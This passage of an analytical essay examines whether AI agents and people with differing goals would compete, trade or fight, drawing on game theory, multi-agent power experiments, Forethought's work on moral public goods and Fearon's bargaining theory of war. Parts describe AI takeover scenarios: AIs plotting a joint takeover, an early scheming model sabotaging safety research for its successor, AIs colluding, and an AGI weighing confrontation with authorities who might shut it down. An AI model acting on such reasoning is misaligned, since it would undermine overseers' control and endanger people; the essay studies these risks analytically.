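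Sharing a goal did little by itself to help the agents coordinate. Without the round of recommendations, agents chose the same question about 21 times per run under either instruction. With it, they did so 12.8 times under the selfish instruction and 8.6 times under the shared one, partly because the cooperative agents spent some of their turns donating. Discussion also used a lot of resources. Under the selfish instruction, the largest model survived three times as long without discussion (15.6 rounds) as with it.

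In a separate version, an agent could spend 10 units to make a question worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3-8B did this, and only under the selfish instruction. It did so four times across all runs, which was 8% of its actions. Sabotage used up the agent's turn, and so a chance to earn energy, and it might not have hurt any particular rival. The selfish agents did find ways to get ahead that required giving up less. They more often recommended the same question to several others while avoiding it themselves, and they sometimes suggested that others donate to them.

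The experiment used small models and only five runs per version, and many results varied widely between runs. It is still good evidence that one sentence in an agent's instructions can change whether it gives energy away. It doesn't show what an AI would do if training had given it one of these goals and its instructions specified the other.

### When power is scarce

Most pairs of agents will have neither the same goal nor directly opposed ones. To study such pairs, some researchers have tried to measure competition for power, roughly the ability to achieve whatever goal one turns out to have. Alex Turner had already formalised power for single agents, and Stavrianos worked with him to extend the definition to multiple agents. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* defines a player's power as the highest expected reward it could get given what the other players are doing, averaged over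 the goals it might have.

Under this definition, players can have power they don't use. Suppose A and B play matching pennies, where A wins if the coins match and B wins if they don't. If both always play heads, A wins every time, but B could win every time by switching to tails, so both have a power of 1. If both play heads 70% of the time, A could win 70% of games by always playing heads, and B could win 70% by always playing tails.

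| Each player's chance of playing heads | A's power | B's power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Stavrianos proved that this holds in general. In a constant-sum game, the players' total power is at least the constant, and it equals the constant only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing its own strategy. No player's power can be less than its expected reward, and the expected rewards add up to the constant, so the total can exceed the constant only if some player could do better with a different strategy. For example, two chess beginners may both have the power to win, which is impossible for two perfect players. The result surprised Turner, who had expected total power to always be constant.

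Stavrianos concludes that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter. One commenter objected that this is nearly obvious, since the better each agent plays a zero-sum game, the harder it is for the others to get what they want. A larger problem is that the theorem assumes agents are opposed, when the question is how far they are. It doesn't show that agents with unrelated goals are playing a constant-sum game.

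In mixed games, total power can be a misleading measure of how opposed the agents' interests are. When both agents share the generator in the earlier example, each could get 8 units by seizing it, so their total power is 16, although the generator produces only 10. If both try to seize it, neither can get more than 2, and total power falls to 4. It falls partly because the agents use energy fighting, not because their interests are completely opposed.

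Stavrianos also suspected that if all the players have identical rewards, each will have as much power as if the others were doing exactly what it wanted, but this can't be right as stated. When two drivers meet on a narrow road and each tosses a coin to choose a side, neither can raise the chance of passing safely above one half by choosing differently, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Yet each would be certain to pass if the other cooperated. Like the copies that went to the same power station, the drivers lack power because they can't coordinate.

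### Unrelated goals in a maze

Experiments need not assume that the agents are opposed. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, placed two simulated agents, one representing a person and the other a powerful AI, in a maze with 31 open cells. The researchers drew each agent's rewards independently at random, so knowing one agent's goal gave no information about the other's. They first trained the "human" while the AI moved at random, then froze the human's behaviour and trained the AI to do as well as possible against it. They repeated this for many pairs of goals.

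They measured each agent's power in every arrangement s of the two agents as

power(s) = (1 − γ) / γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the agent's immediate reward, V(s) is its total reward from then on, and the average runs over the sampled goals. The factor γ says how much the agent cares about the future, since a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its value. At γ = 0.1, a reward two steps away counts for only 1%. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37%.

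They then calculated the correlation between the two agents' power across all the arrangements. A correlation of 1 would mean that the agents agree perfectly about which arrangements are useful, and −1 would mean that whatever helps one agent hurts the other in exact proportion.

| | Agents may occupy the same cell | Agents may not |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

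All four correlations are negative, although the correlation between the agents' goals was zero. The human had more power when it was at a junction, where it had more choices, and less power when the AI was at one. In one position, for example, the short-sighted human's power was 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI was at a junction. Harris and simonsdsuo describe agents in this situation as misaligned by default in what they find useful.

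Because agents could not share a cell, short-sighted agents standing next to each other got in each other's way and both lost power, which gave them a common interest in keeping apart. The same rule let the far-sighted AI trap the human in a dead end, and the AI had the most power where it could do this. This option became noticeable rather suddenly once γ rose above about 0.9. Caring about the future made it more worthwhile to restrict a rival, as with the students who fought more when the future was longer.

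In an earlier experiment, on a grid of nine cells, the correlation for unrelated goals was about −0.5. When the agents always had identical goals, the correlation was exactly 1, and the human had slightly more power with the AI in the centre and itself in a corner than with their positions reversed. When the agents had identical goals with some probability and unrelated ones otherwise, the negative correlation disappeared once that probability reached about 20%. This figure is encouraging, but it depends on this way of mixing goals, and most people would not call an AI safe if it had a one-in-five chance of sharing all our goals.

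These results depend heavily on what the agents cared about. Each agent's rewards depended on the arrangement of both agents, not just on the cell it occupied. An agent might therefore receive a high reward for standing in the north while the other stood in the east. If each agent had cared only about its own position and could walk through the other, neither agent's power would have depended on where the other was, and the correlation over all 961 arrangements would have been exactly zero. The agents' goals were statistically independent but concerned the same space, like those of two people with unrelated tastes furnishing one room.

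Such goals are common enough to matter. People who want farmland and an AI that wants data centres have preferences about the same valley. But the experiment can't show that unrelated goals lead to competition where agents can keep out of each other's way. It also exaggerates the AI's advantage, because the human can't adapt. A correlation of −0.54 is also far from complete opposition. One agent's power accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the other's, which leaves many arrangements that are better for both than the alternatives.

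### What unrelated agents would compete for

Tarsney gives an example in which power isn't scarce. Some friends ordering a pizza all like mushrooms and green peppers, and they are so deferential that if any one of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Once people want different things and won't defer, one person can get the topping they want only if the others can't prevent it, so power becomes at least partly rivalrous. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power for itself must also want to take it from others.

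His analysis suggests one reason agents with unrelated goals may clash less than those in the maze. If there are ten possible outcomes, one kind of power might let its holder rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another might let its holder raise the chance of one outcome to 3 in 12, leaving each of the others at 1 in 12. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome gets an expected utility of 1 from the first kind and 0.92 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 0.11 from the first and 0.25 from the second. If both powers are available, each agent can have the one it prefers, though they could still clash if the outcome the first agent wants to avoid is the one the second wants. The maze experiments couldn't reveal such differences between agents, because they drew every reward from the same uniform distribution.

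Energy is harder to divide in this way. Tarsney suggests that general-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power may improve an agent's prospects whatever it wants. The rivalry is sharpest over near-absolute power, because two agents that disagree can't both have the power to bring about nearly any outcome they like.

Averages over random goals may also be a poor guide to the AI systems people will build. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, criticises the single-agent theorems behind this research, including Turner's result that most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open over being shut down, for assuming almost nothing about an AI's designers. He argues that we need to know how AIs will behave given the choices designers actually make. For example, an agent might be able to help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most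 ways of reassigning the values of these acts would rank something other than helping highest, but that is no reason to expect a decent agent to harm her.

Thorstad also shows that counting options can lead to odd predictions, by replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the world, so the same reasoning implies that most agents would choose to go there. But if a capable agent would recognize that these states are all much the same, we can infer little about what it will do from how many there are. The same doubt applies to the maze, where every arrangement had its own independent reward, however similar it was to the others.

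Thorstad aims these objections at the claim that AI systems will disempower humanity. They do less to show that well-designed systems won't compete with each other. A model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Thorstad's other main target, illustrates this. In their "Bit Universe", an agent can use up an ordered bit in one region to obtain a unit of energy, then use that energy to restore a bit in another. If the agent gives people's region a weight of 0.9 and another region a weight of 1, it gains 0.1 from every bit it moves, so it keeps draining people's region as long as the other region has bits to restore. Thorstad replies that the designers could give people's region the highest weight, and the agent would then move resources there.

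That would help if there were only one AI and one group of people. But suppose two companies each build an AI that gives its own customers' region a weight of 1 and the other company's customers a weight of 0.9. Although both AIs care about everyone, they would still be in a zero-sum contest if they could move resources without loss and fighting used up none. But if each had an even chance of winning and a fight would destroy 6 of 100 units, either AI would rather give the other everything than fight.

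## Gains from trade between agents that are never satisfied

Two agents with linear utility dividing 100 units have nothing to negotiate about unless a fight would waste something. But linear utility in resources isn't enough to make the interests of AIs and people completely opposed. Resources must also be all of one kind, each agent's results must depend only on its own units, neither agent can value anything the other produces, and the two must agree about the odds of uncertain events. Any of these conditions can fail. The first failed for the agents that swapped near galaxies for far ones, so each gained 50% even though both had linear utility.

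### Costs that two agents can share

Suppose agents A and B each hold 50 units of resources, and both need to know how to build a fusion reactor, which takes 10 units to research. If each does the research alone, both have 40 units left. If they split the research and share the design, both have 45. Both gain even if one wants orchids and the other wants digits of pi, because the physics of fusion is the same for both.

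Protection can work in the same way. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an asteroid will destroy everything unless someone uses 20 units to deflect it. Neither agent would do this alone, because keeping 30 of its 50 units for certain is worth less to it than a 70% chance of keeping all 50. If each contributes 10 units, both keep 40 for certain, which is better than the 35 each would expect if nobody acted. Agents in neighbouring galaxies might likewise pool resources to defend against hostile aliens.

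As agents get richer, these gains shrink relative to what they own. If A and B each held 50 million units, splitting the reactor research would increase what each had left by only a ten-millionth, and either agent would willingly build the asteroid defence alone. Sharing research and defence remains important to very rich agents only if knowledge or protection keeps using a large part of what they own, for instance because they want to run enormous simulations.

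### Comparative advantage

Two agents can also gain by specialising, even if one is better at everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

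With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they exchange 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each ends up with the 30 buns and 30 hot dogs it wanted, in less time than it would take alone. In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5, so both gain at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog, including the 2 they trade at. If Sylvania instead took exactly twice as long as Freedonia to make either product, each country could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make a hot dog, and neither would gain by trading. The gain may therefore disappear among very advanced agents if they all end up using the same best methods.

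Economists call this principle comparative advantage, or Ricardo's law. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett cites gains from specialisation as one reason for optimism. He thinks it more likely than not that no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's institutions by surprise. He expects AIs with unintended goals to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade their labour for property, and he argues that people may well benefit from their presence.

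But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the weaker party can live on what it earns. Suppose an AI can do an hour of human work with 0.1 kilowatt-hours. It would pay at most 0.8 kilowatt-hours for a person's eight-hour day, since it could do the work itself for that. A human body uses about 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, so the person couldn't live on the wage, even though they would be better off with the job than without it. As Yudkowsky points out, the arithmetic of the two countries assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of feeding them.

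The stronger party may also value the weaker party's resources more than the goods it produces. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If taking Sylvania's land would save it five hours and conquest would take three, Freedonia would save two hours by conquest and so prefer it to trade. Yudkowsky gives the example of the European settlement of the Americas, where the inhabitants' land was worth more to the newcomers than trade with them. Since war would use up resources, both countries would still prefer a treaty, but Sylvania might have to give up most of its land, keeping only what Freedonia didn't think worth fighting for.

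Barnett's argument therefore depends mainly on his expectation that AIs will remain too weak to overthrow the institutions that protect property. If he is right, trade makes people richer, but if he is wrong, the gains from trade in this example are far too small to protect them.

### Bets that both sides expect to win

Agents that disagree about the odds can both expect to gain from a bet. Suppose A and B own 10 galaxies each. A thinks there is a 60% chance that a distant cluster is uninhabited, and B thinks there is only a 40% chance. If they bet all their galaxies at even odds on whether it is uninhabited, each expects to have 12 afterwards. The total doesn't change, and one of them will end up with nothing.

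Linear agents are the most willing to make such bets. An agent with square-root utility would refuse to stake everything, even at the odds it believes in. But the agents gain only because they disagree. Either might want to look into the disagreement before betting, since the other's eagerness suggests that it has missed something. Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought expect that superintelligent advice could reduce this kind of trade by making investors' expectations differ less often.

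### Products that serve two goals

The same resources can sometimes serve two goals at once. If agent A values only bliss and agent B values only wisdom, they might combine their galaxies and create a society of people who are both blissful and wise.

Suppose two agents each start with one galaxy, from which they could get a value of 1. If the shared society were perfect by both standards, each would get a value of 2, because both galaxies would be doing what it wanted. As in the swap of near and far galaxies, two agents that start with equal shares can at most double the value they get. Forethought notes that a hundredfold gain would require a product that was nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems at once, and doubts that one would usually exist.

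Even a doubling is optimistic. Let a be the fraction of the best possible result that A gets from a unit of the combined product, and b the fraction that B gets. The combined product can make both better off than separate production only if

a + b > 1.

If A wants digits of pi and B wants paperclips, they could build computers out of paperclips. Suppose these computers run at 30% of normal speed and, because of the wiring, contain 60% as many paperclips as B could otherwise make. These fractions add up to 0.9, which is less than 1, so the agents do better by keeping their resources separate. An agent that maximizes one goal usually has to give up a lot of it to serve a second goal too, so the same may be true of most pairs of extreme goals.

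### Goods that everyone values a little

The same arithmetic applies when two agents have a minor value in common. Suppose A values music 0.6 times as much as orchids, and B values music 0.6 times as much as digits of pi. Without an agreement, each spends its 50 units on its favourite. If they agree to spend all 100 on music, each gets the equivalent of 60. If both ratios were 0.4, each would get the equivalent of only 40, so they would not agree.

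A shared value can be much weaker if many agents share it. Return to Forethought's million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with a private good, such as simulations of themselves, or with a common good, such as flourishing civilisations. Suppose that everyone has linear utility, that each values the private good a thousand times as much as the common one, and that nobody cares about anyone else's private good. If g galaxies go to the common good, a person who keeps x galaxies for private use has a utility of

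u = x + g / 1,000.

If everyone chooses the private good, each has a utility of 1. If everyone chooses the common good, each has a utility of 1,000,000 / 1,000 = 1,000. They all gain a thousandfold, although each has given up what they value most. In general, if each of N people values a common good m times as much as a private one, they all gain by switching to the common good when N × m is greater than 1.

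The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls such things moral public goods. In *Moral public goods*, he imagines a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants with logarithmic utility. A dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about a peasant's welfare than about their own, so giving away a dollar is worth only one cent to a noble. But if all the nobles are taxed, the peasants receive $1,000 for every dollar each noble pays, and that $1,000 is worth $10 to each noble. If everyone's taxes are shared out equally, each noble prefers a 90% income tax to no tax, although on these figures a noble would most prefer a rate of about 45%.

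Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that we might all be willing to help relieve poverty if everyone else did. One reader of Christiano's essay doubted that real charity works this way, because people who wanted a world without poverty would try harder to organise joint giving. Donors may care more about being or seeming good. If so, they value the common good less than their donations suggest.

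Forethought also compares different ways of dividing wealth. In its second example, ten billion people have $100 trillion between them. Each person has some ordinary needs and values a dollar of the private good at 0.025 and a dollar of the common good at 0.000000000005.

| Who controls the money | Ordinary needs | Private goods | Common good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
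| Everyone equally, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone equally, acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When everyone acts together, the common good receives ten billion dollars for each dollar that one person gives. The giver values that at 0.05, twice as much as a dollar of the private good. The result depends on the number of people, since each person values the private good five billion times as much as the common one. With fewer than five billion people, the common good would get nothing even if they all cooperated perfectly. Forethought takes this as a reason to distribute power widely, provided that people can coordinate.

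### The temptation not to pay

In the example of the million galaxies, each person would most like to keep their own galaxy for private use while the others fund the common good. Whatever the others do, a person who keeps their galaxy gains 1 and loses 0.001. Governments usually solve this free-rider problem with taxes, and Forethought thinks taxes remain the best solution, although they also force people to pay for things they don't value.

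Voluntary contracts to fund a common good can fail even when everyone would gain from them. Suppose a thousand people each value the common good 1% as much as their private one. A contract says that each person who signs will pay $1 if at least 900 sign, and that otherwise nobody pays. If it succeeds, everyone gets a benefit worth $9, including those who didn't sign. Each person therefore wants to sign only if their signature is likely enough to be the one that brings the total to 900. Forethought calculates that in one equilibrium, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds only about a third of the time.

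The same kind of contract is more likely to succeed when the gain is larger. With 100 million people who value the common good 0.1% as much as the private one, it would succeed 99% of the time. If they value it 0.001% as much, the chance falls to about 0.1%, even though each would still get a benefit worth $900 for $1. (Forethought gives the chance as 0.001%, but its own equation implies the higher figure.) Requiring everyone to sign would remove the temptation to hold back, but one stubborn or confused person could then stop the project.

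Advanced agents might find new ways to avoid contributing. An agent that expected such a contract could change its own values so that it no longer cared about the common good. The organisers would then leave it out of the contract, and the others would provide something it had originally wanted. If every agent did this, none would contribute.

Agents that reason alike may still be able to cooperate. If a million AIs are similar enough that each one's choice is evidence of what the others will choose, an AI might regard itself as choosing for all of them. In the example with a million galaxies, contributing would then be worthwhile if one AI's decision to contribute made each of the others more than 0.1 percentage points more likely to contribute. Forethought is enthusiastic about this kind of cooperation, but it appeals only to agents that count such evidence as a reason to act, and many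 philosophers hold that an agent should consider only what its choice causes.

### When many agents still gain little

The thousandfold gain also depends on the form of people's preferences. Some people spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on each kind of good, however much that spending achieves. If they give 10% to the common good when acting alone, they also give 10% when acting together. Forethought thinks this describes most people today, who rarely give a larger share of their income after learning that charities do far more good than they thought.

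If people's private wants are satiable, dividing wealth among more people can even reduce spending on the common good. Suppose there are 100 units of wealth, and everyone wants one unit for private use and values further units only if they go to the common good. A single ruler would keep one unit and give 99, while ten people with 10 units each would keep one each and give 90 in total. Acting together wouldn't raise that total unless they valued the common good enough to give up their private units as well.

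Cooperation within groups may also fail to reconcile the groups. Forethought describes a nationalist who values a unit of private good at 1, a unit spent on their nation at 0.01 and a unit spent on all humanity at 0.0001. If a billion such nationalists agree to spend one unit each on their nation, each gets 10 million units of value, whereas ten billion people who agree to spend one unit each on humanity get only a million each. The nationalists therefore fund their own nation instead of humanity, and ten such nations would still compete for territory as rivals with linear utility.

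A shared project also does not deter an agent that has a realistic chance of seizing everything. An agent that seized all million galaxies for private use would have a utility of 1,000,000, compared with 1,000 from cooperating. If a failed attempt would destroy the project and leave the agent with nothing, it should try whenever its chance of success exceeds one in a thousand. If the others would continue the project after a failed attempt, the agent has even less to lose, because the project is worth the same to it whoever contributes the resources.

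### Do linear agents have anything in common?

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that agents can gain much from trading with each other if they have linear utility and value the distant future as much as the present. They argue that if each side's best use of resources is very specific, a compromise is unlikely to give either side much more than keeping its own share would. How well each side does would then depend mainly on what it owns before any trade. As a rough guess, they suggest that if one person in a thousand has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about one in a hundred of those with linear preferences of any kind.

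In later work on moral public goods, Forethought also concludes that combined products offer little to linear agents, but it finds large gains in minor values that many agents share. Those gains depend on the agents actually sharing such values. People today widely value health and wealth, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants both favour curing diseases. Once technology lets each of them design an ideal life in detail, their ideals may have very little in common.

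People still seem quite likely to share a slight common value, because for a million people to gain from trade, each needs to value the common good only a little over a millionth as much as their private goods. AIs trained on human writing may share some of those values too. An AI that wants only paperclips shares none of them, and adding more such AIs would not help.

The gains from trade also depend on the number of parties. If all AIs act as one bloc with a single goal and all people act as another, there are only two parties. If they start with equal shares, trade can at most double what each has, and they gain nothing from a shared value unless the weights they place on it add up to more than 1. Calling competition between two such blocs "zero-sum" is inaccurate, but it may be close to the truth once both have the best available technology.

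### When AIs want different things

AIs that want different things may not form a single bloc. Suppose 20 AIs each care only about their own share of resources, with utility linear in that share. If they try to take over together, they have a 50% chance of succeeding, and they would then divide everything equally. A single such AI with the same chance would turn down any offer below half of all resources. But each of the 20 can expect only 2.5%, so a trustworthy offer of 3% would persuade one of them to reveal the plot.

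If people had to give all 20 AIs 2.5% each, they would save nothing. But if losing one member cuts the plotters' chance of success to 10%, each of the remaining 19 can expect only about 0.5%. People could then give the first AI 2.5% to leave the plot and the others 10% between them, a total of 12.5% instead of 50%.

The plotters could respond by offering the wavering AI a larger share. Its loyalty raises their chance of success from 10% to 50%, so it is worth 40% of everything to them, and its defection is worth just as much to people. The two sides' interests are still opposed, but the AI can help either in return for a share, and it will consider which side is more likely to keep its promise. Both sides' promises are hard to believe, so people may be able to win over AIs with a moderate effort to become more trustworthy than the plotters.

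People have an advantage as trading partners over an AI that doesn't exist yet. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers an AI that secretly wants power, has less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, and expects a more capable model to replace it soon. The AI could sabotage safety research in the hope that its successor will take over and reward it, but it can't reach an agreement with the successor in advance, whereas it can negotiate openly with people now.

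Such a deal could work even if the AI has linear utility. Suppose its own chance of taking everything is 1%, and its help would reduce the chance of a later takeover from 50% to 20%. If people offer it 5% of future resources and it thinks there is a 50% chance they will keep their promise, the offer is worth 2.5% of future resources to it, compared with 1% from trying to take everything. People would gain far more than they gave up. Redwood Research adds that companies could change their training data between generations of models, so that a successor would be less likely to share its predecessor's goals.

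AIs plotting a takeover together may not need to trust each other's promises. In the discussion *Why do they collude with each other rather than with some human group?*, one participant suggested that the AIs could arrange for each of them to keep some bargaining power afterward, for example by controlling part of the power supply. The participant accepted that a joint takeover would be noticeably less likely if this were very hard to arrange. An AI that openly planned to lie to people and break the law would also give its partners a reason to doubt its word.

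Alexa Pan is more cautious about what people can offer. In *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026), she agrees that people and an early AI share an interest in preventing a later takeover, but she is less than 80% confident that there will be large and clearly recognisable gains from trade. The human side of any deal will be a company or a few researchers rather than humanity as a whole, and they will have no authority to give away 5% of the future. They might also prefer not to empower the early AI if they find that its values are worse than those they expect its successor to have.

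A deal's feasibility also depends roughly on the product of several factors, including what each side could gain and how far each can trust the other, so moderate weakness in all of them could prevent it. Pan therefore favours buying things that people can check immediately, such as evidence that a model has been sabotaging research, with payments that the AI can use at once. Even these deals take time to arrange, and if AI develops fast enough, there may be very little time between the last model that people can control without paying it and the first that is too powerful for them to buy off.

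## Why agents fight when a deal would suit both

Two agents may fight even when both would prefer an available deal. If a fight uses up 20 of 100 units, only 80 remain for both sides together. As long as they agree about the odds and don't enjoy fighting, some division of the full 100, or some lottery for it, would leave both better off. Fearon pointed out that the main puzzle is why the sides don't agree on such a deal beforehand. Historians often explain a war by showing that each side expected to gain more than it would lose, which leaves that puzzle unsolved.

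Fearon found two explanations convincing for why fully rational opponents fight when a deal would suit both. They may hide how strong or determined they are because bluffing gets them better terms, or they may be unable to bind themselves to the deal. He gave less weight to a third explanation, that some stakes cannot be divided. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict involving advanced AI, adds that agents can commit themselves to incompatible demands and that some may want conflict for its own sake. Having limited wants protects agents against only some of these causes.

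### Hidden strength

Suppose two agents are competing for 100 units, and each is certain it would win a fight that burns 20 of them. With linear utility, each demands at least 80 units, so no division can satisfy both. The table shows the smallest share an agent accepts, depending on how it rates its own chances of winning. Two agents with the same estimate of their own chances can make a deal only if that minimum is 50 units or less.

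| Each agent's estimate of its own chance of winning | Linear | Square root | Satisfied at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 15 |
| 75% | 60 | 45 | 22.5 |
| 90% | 72 | 65 | 27 |
| 100% | 80 | 80 | 30 |

Agents with square-root utility can still settle when both are moderately overconfident, with each putting its chance of winning at up to about 79%. Agents satisfied at 30 can settle even when both are certain they will win.

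Fearon argued that rational agents can disagree about their odds of winning only if one knows something the other doesn't. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it. Fearon conceded that simple errors of judgement may matter more than secrets about military strength. He knew of no clear case in which an opponent's firmness in a crisis made leaders think they were less likely to win.

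Hidden information can also make a low offer worth the risk of a fight. Suppose B makes A a single offer without knowing whether A has a 30% or a 70% chance of winning. A accepts 24 units if it is weak but needs 56 if it is strong. If B offers 56, it keeps 44 for certain. If it offers 24, it keeps 76 when A is weak and gets an average of 24 from fighting when A is strong. When both cases are equally likely, the low offer is worth 50 on average, so a B with linear utility makes it and accepts a 50% chance of a fight. A strong A can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak A would make the same announcement.

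If B has square-root utility, it would rather offer 56 units and be safe. A B that is satisfied with 30 units would do the same, because it would still keep 44. Both avoid the war, but they give a weak opponent as much as a strong one.

### When one side is about to grow stronger

Agents can also fight when neither has any secrets. Suppose A would win with probability 0.7 today but only 0.2 tomorrow, because B is about to switch on a new data centre. Both have linear utility, and a fight still destroys 20 of the 100 units. Striking now is worth 0.7 × 80 = 56 to A. If A waits, B can expect 0.8 × 80 = 64 from a fight tomorrow and will accept nothing less in a deal. That would leave A with at most 36, so A strikes now.

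Both would do better under a permanent 60–40 split in A's favour, since B expects only 24 from a fight today. But B can't commit to respecting the split tomorrow, when it could get at least 64 by breaking it. Fearon emphasises that the declining side in such a case fights to avoid the peace it would otherwise have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for agents who divide a continuing stream of benefits and care about the future nearly as much as the present. If one side's chance of winning is about to fall by Δ, and a fight destroys a fraction d of the total, that side attacks when

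Δ × (1 − d) > d.

In the example, the fall in A's chance of winning (0.5) times what is left after a fight (0.8) is 0.4, twice the 0.2 that the fight destroys. If A's chance were going to fall by less than 0.25, B would accept some deal tomorrow that A would prefer to striking now.

Diminishing utility can prevent a fight, but only if A expects reasonable terms. If both agents have square-root utility, a strike is worth about 39 units to A. B would settle for 51 tomorrow, so A could get as much as 49 by waiting. But A would accept as little as 3 units tomorrow, and if it expects to get only that much from B, it still strikes today.

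B could also hand over 40 units in advance, leaving 60 in dispute, if A can use energy as soon as it receives it. A strike for those 60 would be worth 0.7 × 40 = 28 to A, and tomorrow B would accept 32 of them, which also leaves 28 for A. A then has no reason to strike as long as it gets those terms, and B does better than the 24 it expects from a fight. Giving A land instead would not work as well, because B could take it back once it was stronger.

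Sometimes a concession itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it expected Stalin to use the advantage to press for more. Chips and power stations raise the same problem, since an agent that gives them up will be in a weaker position to bargain later.

An advantage in striking first can rule out peace even if neither agent is growing stronger. Suppose whichever agent attacks first wins with probability 0.7. If utility is linear in resources, each agent needs at least 56 units to prefer peace, so no split of the 100 available satisfies both. A peaceful split is possible with square-root utility, where each needs about 39, or if each is satisfied at 30 and so needs only 21. Fearon compares the linear case to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back.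 Repeated dealings don't help, because the one who is shot can't retaliate later.

Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first had started many wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in that advantage, yet they had kept the peace with the same weapons until that July. He thought it more often raises the risk of war by shrinking the range of safe deals, which makes bluffing and other problems harder to overcome.

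Governments would face A's choice if a rival seemed close to a decisive lead in AI. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* describes war in this situation as a significant risk, mainly because of the commitment problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives three reasons for doubt: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a war against a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Disbelief will do less to prevent war as AI improves, but the danger of nuclear retaliation will remain for as long as the weapons work.

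### Modest agents that cannot prove it

A could safely wait if it knew that B wanted only 30 units. B would take its 30 tomorrow and have no use for the rest, so A would get 70, compared with 56 from striking.

Now suppose A can't check what B wants. It thinks there is a probability q that B is satisfied at 30, and that B otherwise has linear utility. Waiting is then worth at most

70q + 36(1 − q) = 36 + 34q,

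so A strikes unless it is at least 59% sure that B is modest.

Even a modest A, also satisfied with 30 units, might strike. Striking gives it a 70% chance of getting those 30, which is worth 21. If A waits, a modest B would leave it 30 tomorrow, but a greedy B could push it down to 6, the value of a 20% chance of winning 30. Waiting is therefore worth 30q + 6(1 − q), where q is the probability A assigns to B being modest, and A strikes if q is below 62.5%. Two agents that need only 60 units between them could then fight over 100 and destroy 20 of them, only because A fears that B is greedy. B could say that it wants only 30, but a greedy B would say the same. A would hold back if it expected even a greedy B to leave it at least 21.

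*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not trample them if AI gave it a decisive advantage. It concludes that this would be very difficult if they were already confident that the United States would trample them, but considerably more promising if they were unsure. The example supports this, because if A is 50% sure that B is modest, B only has to raise that to about 60%, which is much easier than proving its intentions beyond doubt.

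Fear can also be self-fulfilling. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AGI (an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) and human authorities who can trust it or try to shut it down. In one stable outcome neither side attacks, in another both do, and their expectations help determine which they reach. Fearon thought that two states could easily solve a pure coordination problem by talking. This would be harder for people dealing with an AI, because a hostile AI would have strong reason to claim peaceful intentions.

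### Stakes that cannot be split

If two agents each need 60 of a cluster's 100 machines, no division satisfies both, but they could toss a coin instead of fighting. Powell argues that such a lottery is always possible in principle. If it gives each side the same chance of winning as a fight would, both keep the resources a fight would use up.

After the toss, the loser has nothing, while a fight that destroys 20 machines would give it an even chance of getting 80, so it has no reason to accept the result. Powell therefore treats indivisible stakes as a commitment problem. He compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves the parties the cost of a court case only if the loser can't then go to court. Limited wants don't help in this example, because the agents' fixed need for 60 machines makes the cluster impossible to share.

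### Clashing demands and a taste for conflict

Agents that can bind themselves may do so too early. Suppose two linear agents face the usual even fight, so both would accept any split that gives A between 40 and 60. A can ask for 50 or irrevocably commit to accepting nothing below 60. A thinks B will give way and take 40 with probability r, and will otherwise insist on 50. Asking for 50 gets A 50 either way, while insisting on 60 is worth 60r + 40(1 − r), which is more than 50 if r is above one half. If B reasons the same way, both insist on 60 and they fight, which is worth only 40 to each.

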